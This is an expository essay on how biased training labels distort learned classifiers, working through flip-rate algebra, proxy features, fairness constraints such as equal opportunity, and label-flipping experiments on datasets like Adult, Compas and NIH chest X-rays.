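# Biased training labels, the errors they cause in learned classifiers, and what kind of failure those errors are

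## Training labels, learned classifiers and what it means for a program to fail

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or loan applicants into safe and risky. Programmers usually collect examples that people or institutions have already labelled and run a second program that finds a sorting rule to fit the labels, rather than writing the rule by hand. If the labels are systematically wrong, the rule tends to repeat the errors on new cases.

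Suppose a company pays workers to mark photographs of faces as male or female. The workers go by looks and mark men with soft features as female. A classifier trained on these photographs reproduces the workers' habit exactly, so it outputs "female" for a soft-featured man. The workers would have given the same answer, and it is wrong. In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) use a similar face classifier, though one whose training photographs contain no soft-featured men, to show how badly the usual idea of a correct program fits systems that learn from data.

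### From labelled examples to a classifier

In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe classification using two quantities. X is whatever one can observe about a case, such as the pixels of a photograph or an applicant's income and credit history. Y is the target, which the classifier's makers want to predict, and in the simplest case it is either 1 or 0. A classifier is a function f that takes X and returns a guess at Y.

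To build f, developers assemble a training set of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is a past case and each y is the answer recorded for it, called the training label. They also choose a loss, a number that measures how bad it is to guess one thing when the label is another. The simplest loss is 1 when the guess differs from the label and 0 when it matches. A training procedure, itself an ordinary program, then searches for a function with a low average loss over the training set, and the function it returns is the learned model. In least squares, for instance, the procedure looks for a score r(x) that minimizes the sum of the squared differences (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². A cut-off then turns the score into a yes or a no.

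Under the simplest loss, the best possible classifier outputs 1 whenever the probability that Y = 1, given the observed features, is above one half. If seven in ten applicants with a certain credit history repay their loans, the best classifier outputs "repays" for all ten and is wrong about three. No better procedure could avoid those three errors without more information about the applicants. (If a wrong "yes" costs more than a wrong "no", the cut-off moves up from one half.)

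This describes an ideal, since developers have only a finite sample and never the true probabilities. A more basic limit is that the training procedure computes the loss from the y's in the file and has no other information about the correct answers. Where the y's are wrong, a low loss means that the classifier's predictions closely match wrong answers.

A low loss on the training set proves little, because a program could reach it by storing the answers. Developers therefore test on examples that training did not use. The best test would be a large fresh sample, as the same textbook's chapter *Datasets* explains, but collecting one for every model is too slow and expensive for most developers. Instead, they split one dataset in two, train on the first part and keep the second, the held-out test set, for scoring.

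As a result, the same people usually produced the labels in both parts, working from the same instructions. Sometimes dataset creators deliberately make the two parts alike. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used as a benchmark since the 1990s, derives from a government dataset whose training digits came from census employees and whose test digits came from high-school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two sources before splitting them, so that results would not depend on which digits landed in which part. This was sensible for comparing learning methods, but a test set labeled the same way as the training set can hide labeling errors. In the face classifier's data, the workers who marked soft-featured men as female in the training set did the same in the test set, so each time the classifier repeats their mistake, its answer matches the test label and counts as correct.

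### What a label records

The target and the label are different things, although a dataset usually stores them in one column. Someone has to choose the target and, if people label the data by hand, write down what they should look for. Labelling can take so much work that people are reluctant to repeat it to check for mistakes. About 49,000 online workers labelled ImageNet, the image collection behind much of modern computer vision.

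Often the target is not recorded at all. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give the example of an employer who wants the candidate most likely to succeed. "Success" is vague, and the employer observes it only in the people it hired. Developers therefore tend to train on the data they have, such as past evaluators' ratings, and hope that the ratings track success closely enough.

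Labels can be wrong in two ways. Random label error occurs about equally often whoever the case concerns, as when a worker presses the wrong key or a clerk misreads a form. With enough examples, it does limited damage. If one in ten labels is wrong among a thousand similar photographs, nine hundred are still right, and a rule that follows the majority recovers the correct answer. Label bias is error that is more frequent for one group, or that runs in a fixed direction for that group. Collecting more labels from the same source repeats this pattern. How much of the pattern the classifier learns depends on how strong it is and on how much information the inputs contain about the group.

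Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, put a number on the simplest kind of label bias. Their "flip factor", or flip rate, is the share of one group's true positive labels that the dataset records as negative:

flip rate = P(label is negative | target is positive, person belongs to the group)

At a flip rate of 0.2, one in five qualified members of the group enters the training set as unqualified.

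Label bias can occur even when the labeller is unprejudiced and the record is accurate. Isley and colleagues cite an algorithm that predicted patients' future health spending as a stand-in for their need for care. White patients, on average, spend more than equally sick Black patients, so an accurate spending figure can still understate a Black patient's need. Spending here is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that developers use in place of the target. Arrests are a proxy label for crime. Police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, and some offences there lead to arrests that similar offences elsewhere would not.

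A proxy feature, despite the similar name, is an input that reveals which group a person belongs to without naming the group. A first name on a résumé can do this alone, but more often many weak hints do it together. *Classification* gives the example of a browsing history, where a visit to Pinterest is only slightly correlated with being female, but a few hundred such correlations allow a fairly accurate guess. Isley and colleagues found an extreme case in real applications to a master's programme. They removed the gender field but kept the résumés, essays, transcripts and letters of recommendation. A model using numerical summaries of those texts could still tell men from women almost perfectly. Given one randomly chosen applicant of each gender, it ranked the pair correctly 99.6% of the time. Some of that accuracy is unsurprising, since letter writers use pronouns, but the result shows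 that deleting the gender column does little to hide gender.

The same quantity can be a proxy label in one system and a proxy feature in another. For example, a count of arrests is a proxy label in a system that predicts crime and may be a proxy feature in one that predicts loan repayment. When labels are biased against a group, a classifier can lower its loss by using information about who belongs to the group, and proxy features supply that information even if the developers have removed every explicit mention of it.

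### Who gets missed

Accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right, is a poor guide to errors of this kind. A classifier that predicts that no driver will die on the road next year is highly accurate but useless, because it misses every driver who will. To measure how well a classifier identifies positive cases, researchers use the true positive rate, which is the share of truly positive cases that it labels positive. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups' true positive rates.

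Suppose a college has 100 qualified applicants in each of two groups, A and B. Its past evaluators wrongly rejected applicants from one school. Forty of the qualified applicants in group B attended that school, and nobody in group A did. A classifier trained on those past decisions has fully learned to reject applicants from that school.

Group A: 100 qualified, 100 accepted, true positive rate 100/100 = 1.00  
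Group B: 100 qualified, 60 accepted, true positive rate 60/100 = 0.60

The equal opportunity gap is 0.40, but the college can compute this only if it knows who is truly qualified. Suppose its test set uses labels that the evaluators made in the old way. By those labels, group B has only 60 qualified applicants. The classifier accepts all 60, so the group's true positive rate is 60/60 and the gap is zero. The two calculations use the same classifier and the same decisions, but different reference standards. A reference standard is whatever a tester compares an output with to judge whether it is right or wrong.

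Researchers can avoid this in an experiment by corrupting only the training labels and leaving the test labels alone, as Ceccon and colleagues do. They call such a test set unbiased only in the sense that it is a random sample of the original dataset. If the original labels were biased, the test labels are too.

### Three ways for a sorting program to fail

For ordinary software the reference standard is the specification, a statement of what the system is supposed to do. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* is an app that filters nuisance calls. Its specification requires the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update the list at set intervals, check each incoming call against it and block any match. When the app and the specification disagree, the developers have to change the app. That is what separates a specification from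 a description, which one would correct to fit the thing it describes. (Developers do sometimes revise a specification, for instance after finding that it never captured what the customer wanted.)

Philosophers of computing call an error in a computing system a miscomputation. Some of them divide correctness into three kinds, all of which a working system needs. A program that sorts numbers can illustrate the difference. Its specification is to return the numbers it is given in ascending order.

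Functional correctness means that the system does all and only what its specification requires. Suppose the programmer picks a sorting method that discards repeated numbers. Given 3, 1, 3, the program returns 1, 3. The program is functionally incorrect because it drops a number, even though the code implements the method correctly and the machine runs without error.

Procedural correctness means that the system carries out its algorithm as the designer intended. Suppose the algorithm sorts a list by sweeping along it, swapping any neighbours in the wrong order, and repeating until a sweep makes no swaps, but the programmer forgets the repetition. The program sorts 2, 1, 3 correctly in one sweep, but it turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3. A tester who tried only the first list would have passed the program, which illustrates the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs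 but never prove that there are none.

Executional correctness means that the program runs without error on its hardware. A sorting program can fail in this way even if its method is sound and the code follows it. For example, a faulty memory chip might turn a 3 into a 7 halfway through, so that the list 3, 1, 2 comes back as 1, 2, 7.

An engineer can locate each of these faults because the specification defines the correct output for every list, including lists nobody has tried.

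### The classifier that did what it was trained to do

Buda and colleagues divide a machine-learning system into the training sample, the program that learns from it, and the resulting learned model. This division makes it easier to look for the fault in the face classifier. Its training procedure is ordinary software meant to find a function with a low loss on the examples it receives, and it found one. The code followed the algorithm and the hardware didn't fail, so the procedure has no obvious fault in procedural or executional correctness.

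The comparison with sorting does not extend to functional correctness. The learned model can be judged functionally incorrect only against a specification, and nobody wrote one setting out which arrangements of pixels make a male face. If anyone could have written it, the company would hardly have needed the workers' labels. According to Buda and colleagues, the learned model has no functional specification level of its own, because its behavior results from running the training procedure on the training sample.

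Either the training labels or the company's intention to tell men from women might fill the gap. If the labels are the standard, the classifier is right to output "female" for the soft-featured man, and a classifier that output "male" would be wrong. Buda and colleagues accept this odd consequence for their own example, where the true answer counts as a miscomputation if the training sample is the reference. If the company's intention is the standard, the classifier has plainly failed. But that intention does not determine the output for a new photograph in the way that "ascending order" determines the output for a new list, and the company's only working method for determining it was to ask the workers.

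The man has a real complaint, even though the training procedure worked correctly and the learned model broke no written rule. One could blame the specification, since the labels served as the specification and were wrong. One could also blame the training, which includes choosing the data as well as running the code, or blame both. Or one could hold that no part of the computing system failed, because the whole mistake occurred before any program ran.

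## What the mathematics says about learning from biased labels

If the bias in the labels follows a simple pattern, a few lines of algebra show how much it harms a classifier. Suppose one group's labels have a flip rate of f (which no longer stands for the classifier) and no other errors, and everyone else's labels are correct. Suppose also that the flips occur at random among the group's qualified members, so an outstanding candidate is as likely to be mislabeled as a borderline one.

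### How flipped labels raise the bar

Take a member of the group whose true probability of being qualified, given the observed features, is p. The dataset lists this person as qualified only if the person is qualified and the label did not flip, so

recorded probability = (1 − f) × p

A classifier that is optimal for the recorded labels accepts anyone whose recorded probability is above one half. In terms of the true probability, it accepts only people with

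p > 1 / (2(1 − f))

With no flips, this is the usual bar of 0.5. The bar rises to 0.625 at f = 0.2 and to about 0.83 at f = 0.4. Once half of the positive labels flip, it reaches 1 and the classifier rejects the whole group, even its strongest members. A cut-off of t becomes t/(1 − f), so a stricter cut-off reaches 1 at a lower flip rate. A lender that wants a better than 80% chance of repayment would reject everyone in the group at a flip rate of only 0.2.

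Now take 1,000 members of the group: 300 strong candidates, 200 middling ones and 500 weak ones. One in five positive labels flips.

| Candidates | True probability | Truly qualified | Recorded probability | Recorded as qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 strong | 0.9 | 270 | 0.72 | 216 |
| 200 middling | 0.6 | 120 | 0.48 | 96 |
| 500 weak | 0.1 | 50 | 0.08 | 40 |

The best classifier accepts the strong and middling candidates under the true labels, but only the strong ones under the recorded labels, because the middling candidates' probability of a positive label falls below 0.5, from 0.6 to 0.48. The true positive rates below use the true labels.

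| Classifier | True positive rate | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for true labels | 88.6% | 84.0% | 77.2% |
| Optimal for biased labels | 61.4% | 80.0% | 78.0% |

A developer who compares these two classifiers on held-out data with the same bias will choose the worse one, because it scores higher there.

### When the inputs leave out the group

This derivation assumes that the classifier can apply a separate bar to the affected group. Suppose instead that the inputs omit group membership, and that only group B suffers from flipped labels. Among qualified people with a given set of features, let q be the share who belong to group B. A qualified person with those features then loses the label with probability f × q, and the same steps as before give a bar of

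p > 1 / (2(1 − fq))

We can see the effect of q by adding a group A of 1,000 people, all correctly labelled, with the same mix of strong, middling and weak candidates. If the features carry no information about group membership, q is one half everywhere. At f = 0.2 the bar is then 0.556, so the middling candidates in both groups still clear it and the flipped labels do no harm.

If we add a proxy feature, such as attendance at certain schools, that 90% of group B and 10% of group A share, then q is 0.9 among people who attended those schools. The recorded probability for middling candidates from those schools falls to 0.492, so the classifier rejects them. Middling candidates from other schools have a recorded probability of 0.588, so it accepts them. The table gives the true positive rate in each group.

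| What the inputs reveal | f = 0.2, group A | f = 0.2, group B | f = 0.4, group A | f = 0.4, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the group | 88.6% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| School attended | 85.9% | 64.1% | 85.9% | 64.1% |
| Group membership | 88.6% | 61.4% | 88.6% | 61.4% |

Proxy features therefore decide who bears the error. At the lower flip rate, removing them protects group B at no cost to anyone. At the higher rate, removing them closes the equal opportunity gap by making group A's middling candidates share the loss, although nobody mislabelled them, and group B does slightly worse than before. (In real datasets too, Ceccon and colleagues found, the gap grows faster with the flip rate where proxies are strong.)

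Giving a model an extra input can make its predictions worse when the training labels are biased. Developers often assume that an extra input can only help, since a training procedure can ignore whatever is useless. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) works out when that assumption fails. If two people have the same number of past arrests and offending hardly varies between neighbourhoods, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there. That person is still more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model trained on arrests therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

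Their general condition compares people who are alike on all the other inputs. If, among these people, the extra input rises with the label and falls with the target, or the reverse, leaving it out gives better predictions of the target. This version applies where the prediction is linear in the extra input. Where the label differs from the target only by independent random noise, extra inputs generally help. The condition is hard to check because developers can measure how neighbourhood relates to arrests but have no data on how it relates to crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore had to simulate the offending when they analysed 25,918 real felony cases.

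### Other patterns of label error

Labels can also err in the other direction. In Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, each group has two error rates: a share a of its positives that become negative and a share b of its negatives that become positive. The recorded probability is then (1 − a − b)p + b, and the bar becomes

p > (1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b)

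If a and b are equal and below one half, the bar stays at one half. Random label error therefore does little lasting damage, because the effects of errors in the two directions cancel out. If only negatives flip, the bar drops and the classifier becomes too lenient towards the group. At b = 0.2, it accepts anyone above 0.375.

In all of these models, as long as a and b add up to less than one, a person with a higher true probability also has a higher recorded probability. The ranking within each group is therefore unchanged, and only the cut-off is wrong. Sharma and Deshpande (2024) proved in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that this still holds when some of the group's records are also missing, at different rates for positive and negative cases.

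The ranking can be wrong when the flip rate depends on a person's features. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, allow for this by replacing f with a function of the features, so that the recorded probability is (1 − f(x)) × p. In the extreme case of the college whose evaluators turned down everyone from one school, the flip rate is 1 for that school and 0 for every other, so the college's best candidates may rank below its worst.

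All of this assumes that everyone gets a label. Often only some people do, and then prejudice can have the opposite effect. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) considers police who search pedestrians for contraband. If officers search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion than white ones, those searches find contraband less often. A model trained on the results then predicts a lower risk for Black pedestrians than it would have if the officers had applied the same standard to everyone.

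Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It occurs only if officers record contraband accurately and act on cues, such as a person's manner, that are missing from the data. If developers instead train the model to predict whether an officer would search someone, the model reproduces the officers' prejudice. So "bias in, bias out" holds when the label is itself the biased decision, as with the flipped labels in the example.

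### Why the true positive rate survives

Uniform flipping does not change the measured share of qualified people a classifier accepts. Of the 440 qualified people in group B, the classifier that is optimal for the true labels accepts 390. After the flips, the dataset lists 352 people as qualified, and the classifier accepts 312 of them. Both shares are 88.6%, because the flips removed one in five of the people labeled qualified and one in five of those the classifier accepts.

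Accuracy is not protected in this way. The 78 accepted people whose labels flipped now count as wrongly accepted, and 10 of the qualified people whom the classifier wrongly rejected now count as correct rejections, so its measured errors rise from 160 to 228. For the classifier that accepts only strong candidates, the same flips add 54 apparent errors and make 34 real errors count as correct, so its total rises from 200 to 220. This classifier now appears more accurate than the first because it rejects more of the people whose labels flipped.

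A tester with only biased labels could therefore still measure the equal opportunity gap correctly if the flips were uniform, but that is a strong assumption. If the same 88 flips all fell on middling candidates, the classifier that accepts only strong candidates would appear to find 270 of 352 qualified people, or 76.7%, when it really finds 61.4%. A tester who knew that 88 qualified people had been labeled unqualified, but not which ones, could use the bounds that Fogliato and colleagues derive, which put the true positive rate between 61.4% and 81.4%.

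Such ranges can be wide enough to overturn a finding. Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed data on COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had criticised COMPAS in 2016 for its unequal error rates for white and Black defendants, and critics had replied that these could follow from unequal rates of reoffending. But the recorded label is rearrest, so some reoffenders go uncounted. Fogliato and colleagues therefore supposed that white and Black defendants reoffend at the same rate, which would mean that 12% of the white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested. Under most assumptions about how COMPAS had scored those people, the racial disparities were larger than those ProPublica had observed.

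### Recovering the right classifier

If flipping the labels leaves the true positive rate unchanged, a developer can use that rate to correct the training. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies a learner that picks the most accurate classifier among those whose true positive rates, measured on the biased labels, are equal in both groups. This constraint, called equal opportunity, does not require the developer to know the flip rate.

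It works in the example. With group A correctly labelled and a flip rate of 0.2 in group B, the learner has to treat the middling candidates of both groups alike. Accepting those in group B adds 8 apparent errors, but accepting those in group A removes 40, so the learner correctly accepts both. It would wrongly reject both only if group B were more than five times as large as group A, because the apparent errors added in B would then outnumber those removed in A.

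Blum and Stangl prove this for a more general model, under quite strong assumptions:

- The best classifier for each group accepts the same share of that group.
- True labels depart from the best classifier's answer at random, with the same probability e for everyone.
- The flips are uniform among group B's positives, and group A's labels are right.
- The learner has unlimited data.

Let r be group B's share of the population. For flipped labels alone, their condition simplifies to

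r × f < (1 − 2e) / (2(1 − e))

Without the constraint, the learner rejects everyone in group B once f alone exceeds the right-hand side. With e = 0.2, this happens when the flip rate exceeds 0.375. With the constraint, if group B makes up a quarter of the population, the learner recovers the right classifier at any flip rate below 1.

The proof has two parts. The first is that the right classifier meets the constraint on the biased data, because its true positive rate is equal in the two groups and uniform flipping doesn't change that rate. The second is that no other classifier that meets the constraint appears more accurate on that data. At a high flip rate, rejecting all of group B would appear accurate for that group, but the learner would then have to reject all of group A too, which would cause many errors because group A's labels are correct.

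Other constraints may not work as well as equal opportunity. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so the classifier must accept the same share of unqualified people in each group. In the example, the right classifier has a false positive rate of 19.6% in group A but appears to have a rate of 29.0% in group B, because accepted people whose labels were flipped count as false positives. The constraint therefore excludes this classifier. Blum and Stangl also dismissed demographic parity, which requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group, but their counterexample has positive cases missing from the data. Sharma and Deshpande later found the exact conditions under which demographic parity succeeds. When flipped labels are the only bias, these conditions reduce to the same inequality as for equal opportunity.

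A developer can also give group B's recorded positives more weight in training. If both groups have the same share of qualified people, a weight of about 1.45 restores the balance in the example and brings the middling candidates back above the threshold. Blum and Stangl show that this repair can fail if records are missing as well as mislabelled. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) gives another way to choose weights and proves that it yields an approximately unbiased classifier from finite data, assuming an unbiased ground truth exists.

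Sharma and Deshpande relaxed several of Blum and Stangl's assumptions and proved that the original conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Recovery still works when the randomness in the true labels varies from person to person, provided it stays below a limit under one half and the groups have equal shares of qualified people. For populations with any distribution, recovery still works on clear cases if the classifier may abstain on doubtful ones. Their results still require the right classifier to have equal true positive rates across groups to begin with. They also let the bias act repeatedly, as in a pipeline where each stage passes biased data to the next, and derived limits on how many rounds the method can tolerate.

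A change in the direction of the errors does more damage. Sharma and Deshpande give a formula for the true positive rate measured on biased labels. It is a weighted average of the real true positive rate and the false positive rate, where the weight on the false positive rate is the share of recorded positives that are really negative. When only positives flip, that share is zero, so the measured rate equals the real one. Suppose instead that one in five positives and one in five negatives flip in group B. An unconstrained learner still finds the right classifier, because the threshold is still one half. But that classifier now appears to have a true positive rate of 72.0% in group B against 88.6% in group A. An equal opportunity constraint rules it out, so a developer who adds the constraint to be fair makes things worse.

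Wang and colleagues prove that requiring equal true positive rates on biased labels can make a classifier useless. Their proof assumes two identical groups, one of which has label errors in both directions at equal rates, and a single rule for everyone. The only classifiers with exactly equal true positive rates on those labels accept qualified and unqualified people equally often. When Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the women's labels in census data, the requirement cut accuracy for men, whose labels were clean, from 80.4% to 73.0%.

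So the constraint corrects one kind of label bias but does harm when applied to another. Blum and Stangl's assumption that the groups are equal is plausible in some settings, such as their example of alleged crimes that occur at similar rates across groups but lead to very different arrest rates. But a developer needs another source of evidence that the assumption holds, because the biased data cannot show it.

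### Different populations, identical data

The recorded probabilities in group B were 0.72, 0.48 and 0.08. They fit two populations equally well: one with true probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and a flip rate of 0.2, and one with true probabilities of 0.72, 0.48 and 0.08 and no flipped labels. The developer can't tell the two apart by sampling more people, yet the middling candidates should be accepted in the first and rejected in the second.

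Any flip rate from 0 to 0.28 is compatible with these numbers, since a higher rate would require a probability above 1 for the strong candidates. The right answer for the middling candidates changes at a flip rate of just 0.04, so even a small doubt about the labels makes that answer uncertain.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when even unlimited data would not determine it. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) gives a general method for constructing such cases. The method mixes a little of the unqualified people's features into the description of the qualified people and adjusts the error rates to compensate, which leaves the observed data exactly the same.

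Knowing the true share of qualified people from another source is enough to find the flip rate if only positive labels flip, all at the same rate, but not in general. For example, if 44% are truly qualified and 35.2% are recorded as qualified, the flip rate must be 0.2. Blum and Stangl's result gets the true share from group A's correct labels and the assumption that the groups are alike.

When labels can flip in both directions, knowing each category's true share of the population is rarely enough to identify the best classifier. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) proves that it is enough only if there are exactly two categories and each makes up half the population. In that case, a developer can accept everyone whose probability of a positive recorded label is above average, because the average corresponds to a true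 probability of one half whatever the error rates are. But nobody can confirm from the mislabelled data that the split is half and half.

Some methods settle the matter by assumption. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) assumes that the true probabilities are the "cleanest" ones that fit, meaning that no more noise could be removed from them. If only positives flip, this assumption would put the flip rate in the example at 0.28 and make every strong candidate certain to be qualified. It happens to lead to the right decision about the middling candidates, but it would lead to the same decision if the labels were correct, and that decision would then be wrong.

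Any method for detecting label bias therefore needs a fact or an assumption from outside the dataset. The labels also can't fully serve as a specification, because they alone don't determine which classifier would be correct for the target, however carefully the developers inspect them.

### Is the trade-off between accuracy and fairness real?

Whether a fairness constraint lowers a classifier's accuracy can depend on which labels are used to measure it. Developers who add a constraint usually see accuracy fall, and many researchers assume that fairness and accuracy trade off. One reason to expect this is that the most accurate classifier for a population may violate a given constraint, as *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) notes, and any classifier that meets the constraint can then at best match its accuracy. In the two-group example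 with a flip rate of 0.2, the equal opportunity constraint lowers accuracy on the recorded labels from 81.0% to 80.6% but raises accuracy on the true labels from 82.0% to 84.0%.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that the trade-off comes from biased data more generally. In their example, unqualified people in the privileged group score 0 on an exam on average, and qualified people score 4. In the disadvantaged group the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified people less well. Half of each group is qualified, and in both groups the scores of qualified and unqualified people each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

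The most accurate cut-off for each group is halfway between the average scores of its qualified and unqualified members, at 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged one. These cut-offs yield true positive rates of 97.7% and 93.3%. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2 equalises the rates, but the trade-off is that more unqualified people are accepted and accuracy in that group drops from 93.3% to 90.9%. Dutta and colleagues describe an "ideal" population in which the disadvantaged group's unqualified members score 0 on average, the same as the privileged group's. For that population, a cut-off of 2 is both fair and the most accurate possible. They prove that such ideal populations exist whenever the data separate qualified from unqualified people less well in one group than in the other, and they conclude that developers should measure accuracy against the ideal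 data.

The result is weaker than it may sound. Dutta and colleagues assume that the labels are right and that the bias lies in the features. Under that assumption, the people labeled unqualified who get in under the lower cut-off really are unqualified, and a college that admits them is worse off. They also assume from the start that there is no trade-off in people's underlying abilities. They acknowledge that the ideal population isn't unique, and a proof that one exists is no evidence that the actual applicants would look like it if the exam were fair.

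Their practical remedy seems sounder to me than their redefinition of accuracy would be on its own: collect more information about the disadvantaged group.

In the exam example, adding a second test would cut the lowest achievable error in the disadvantaged group from 6.7% to 5.7% if the group's qualified members scored one point higher on that test than its unqualified members.

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, object that Dutta and colleagues approximate the error rates, and that equality in the approximation does not guarantee equal opportunity. Under their own stricter definition, a population is ideal only if the best classifier is exactly fair however one weighs wrongful acceptances against wrongful rejections. For a single bell-shaped score, the groups must match on three quantities: the distance between the qualified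 and unqualified averages, measured in standard deviations; the ratio between the spreads of qualified and unqualified scores; and the ratio of qualified to unqualified people. In the exam example, the groups differ on the first, with a distance of 4 in one and 3 in the other. Sharma and colleagues look for the ideal population closest to the data, which gives developers a definite target, but a population close to biased data may not be close to the truth.

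The case for calling the trade-off an artefact is clearer when labels have been flipped. In the two-group example, the accuracy that seems to be lost under the constraint is only agreement with wrong labels, so losing it harms nobody. But developers can't tell that they are in this situation unless they know that the labels are wrong and in which direction, and the recorded data fit the opposite explanation equally well.

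## Experiments that put known bias into training labels

To measure how much harm label errors do, researchers can take a dataset whose labels are treated as correct and corrupt only the training labels. They train one model on the original labels and another on the corrupted ones, then score both on the unchanged test labels. The models differ only in their training labels, so any difference in error beyond the usual variation between training runs comes from the corruption.

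Models trained on the original labels often already produce different results for different groups, so experimenters should measure how much the gap changes when they alter the labels, rather than its size. In one set of census data, a model trained on the original labels had a true positive rate 36 percentage points lower for unmarried people than for married people. Isley and colleagues show that a model can score male-presenting and female-presenting versions of the same application differently even when its training labels are unbiased.

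### Flipping one group's positive labels

Ceccon and colleagues ran this experiment on seven datasets. Five are tables of records:

- Adult, from the 1994 US census, where the target is an income above $50,000
- Compas, on defendants, where a positive label means no recorded reoffence within two years
- Crime, on US communities, where a positive label means a low rate of violent crime
- Folktables, from a US census survey, where the target is having a job
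- German, on loan applicants, where a positive label means a good credit risk

The other two datasets contain medical images. One is a set of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 conditions. The other is Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs labelled here by whether they show a tumour. The experiments used Adult twice, once to compare women with men and once to compare unmarried with married people.

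The researchers trained three standard models (logistic regression, random forests and support vector classifiers) on the tables and neural networks on the images. No model received the group as an input or had any correction for fairness. They flipped a random share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, at flip rates of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and trained each model ten times from different random seeds. They also flipped labels in the validation data, which developers use to tune a model, so tuning couldn't correct for the flips.

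The table gives the average equal opportunity gap. Results for the tabular data use logistic regression. Proxy strength measures how well a classifier can predict group membership from the same inputs. It is the probability that the classifier correctly ranks a random pair of people, one from each group, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The last column comes from a separate experiment that left the labels unchanged and removed the whole group from the training data.

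| Data and affected group | Proxy strength | No flips | f = 0.2 | f = 0.8 | f = 1 | Group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, women | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Crime, non-white | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Adult, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
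| German, aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Compas, Black defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Folktables, non-white people | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The standard deviation across the ten runs is mostly 0.05 or less, but it ranges from 0.07 to 0.17 for Crime and German, so the small changes in those rows could be due to chance.

At a flip rate of 0.2, the gap for women rises from 0.08 to 0.21 in Adult and from 0.01 to 0.09 in the X-rays. Both increases are much larger than the run-to-run variation. The four rows with the strongest proxies also have the four largest gaps when every positive label is flipped. Gender can be predicted almost perfectly from the X-ray images, even though the X-ray data has no column that indicates it.

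The eight rows differ in many other ways, so they are weak evidence that proxies are responsible. Ceccon and colleagues ran a better test by varying the proxies within each dataset. They removed the feature most correlated with the group, retrained the model, and repeated this until the remaining inputs no longer revealed group membership. In both Adult and Folktables, the gap grew less steeply with the flip rate when the proxies were weaker.

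### A small gap can hide a large loss

The equal opportunity gap hardly moves in Compas or Folktables, but the true positive rates behind it behave quite differently in the two.

| Data | Group | f = 0 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.8 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | Women | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| NIH | Men | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| | Women | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
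| Compas | White | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| | Black | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Folktables | White | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| | Non-white | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

In Compas, both groups' true positive rates fall sharply. When every Black defendant's positive label is flipped, the model correctly identifies only 22% of the white defendants and 7% of the Black defendants who have no recorded reoffence. The gap is 0.15, slightly smaller than with the original labels. The support vector classifier predicts that everyone will reoffend, so both rates and the gap are zero. Because the proxies in Compas are weak, the damage extends to white defendants too.

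Folktables has equally weak proxies, but flipped labels do much less damage there, probably because non-white people make up only 11% of its records. If its inputs revealed nothing about ethnicity, the formula for the raised bar would give only about 0.56, up from 0.5, even with all of the group's positive labels flipped. Black defendants make up a much larger share of Compas, so flipping their labels changes a much larger share of the examples behind each prediction.

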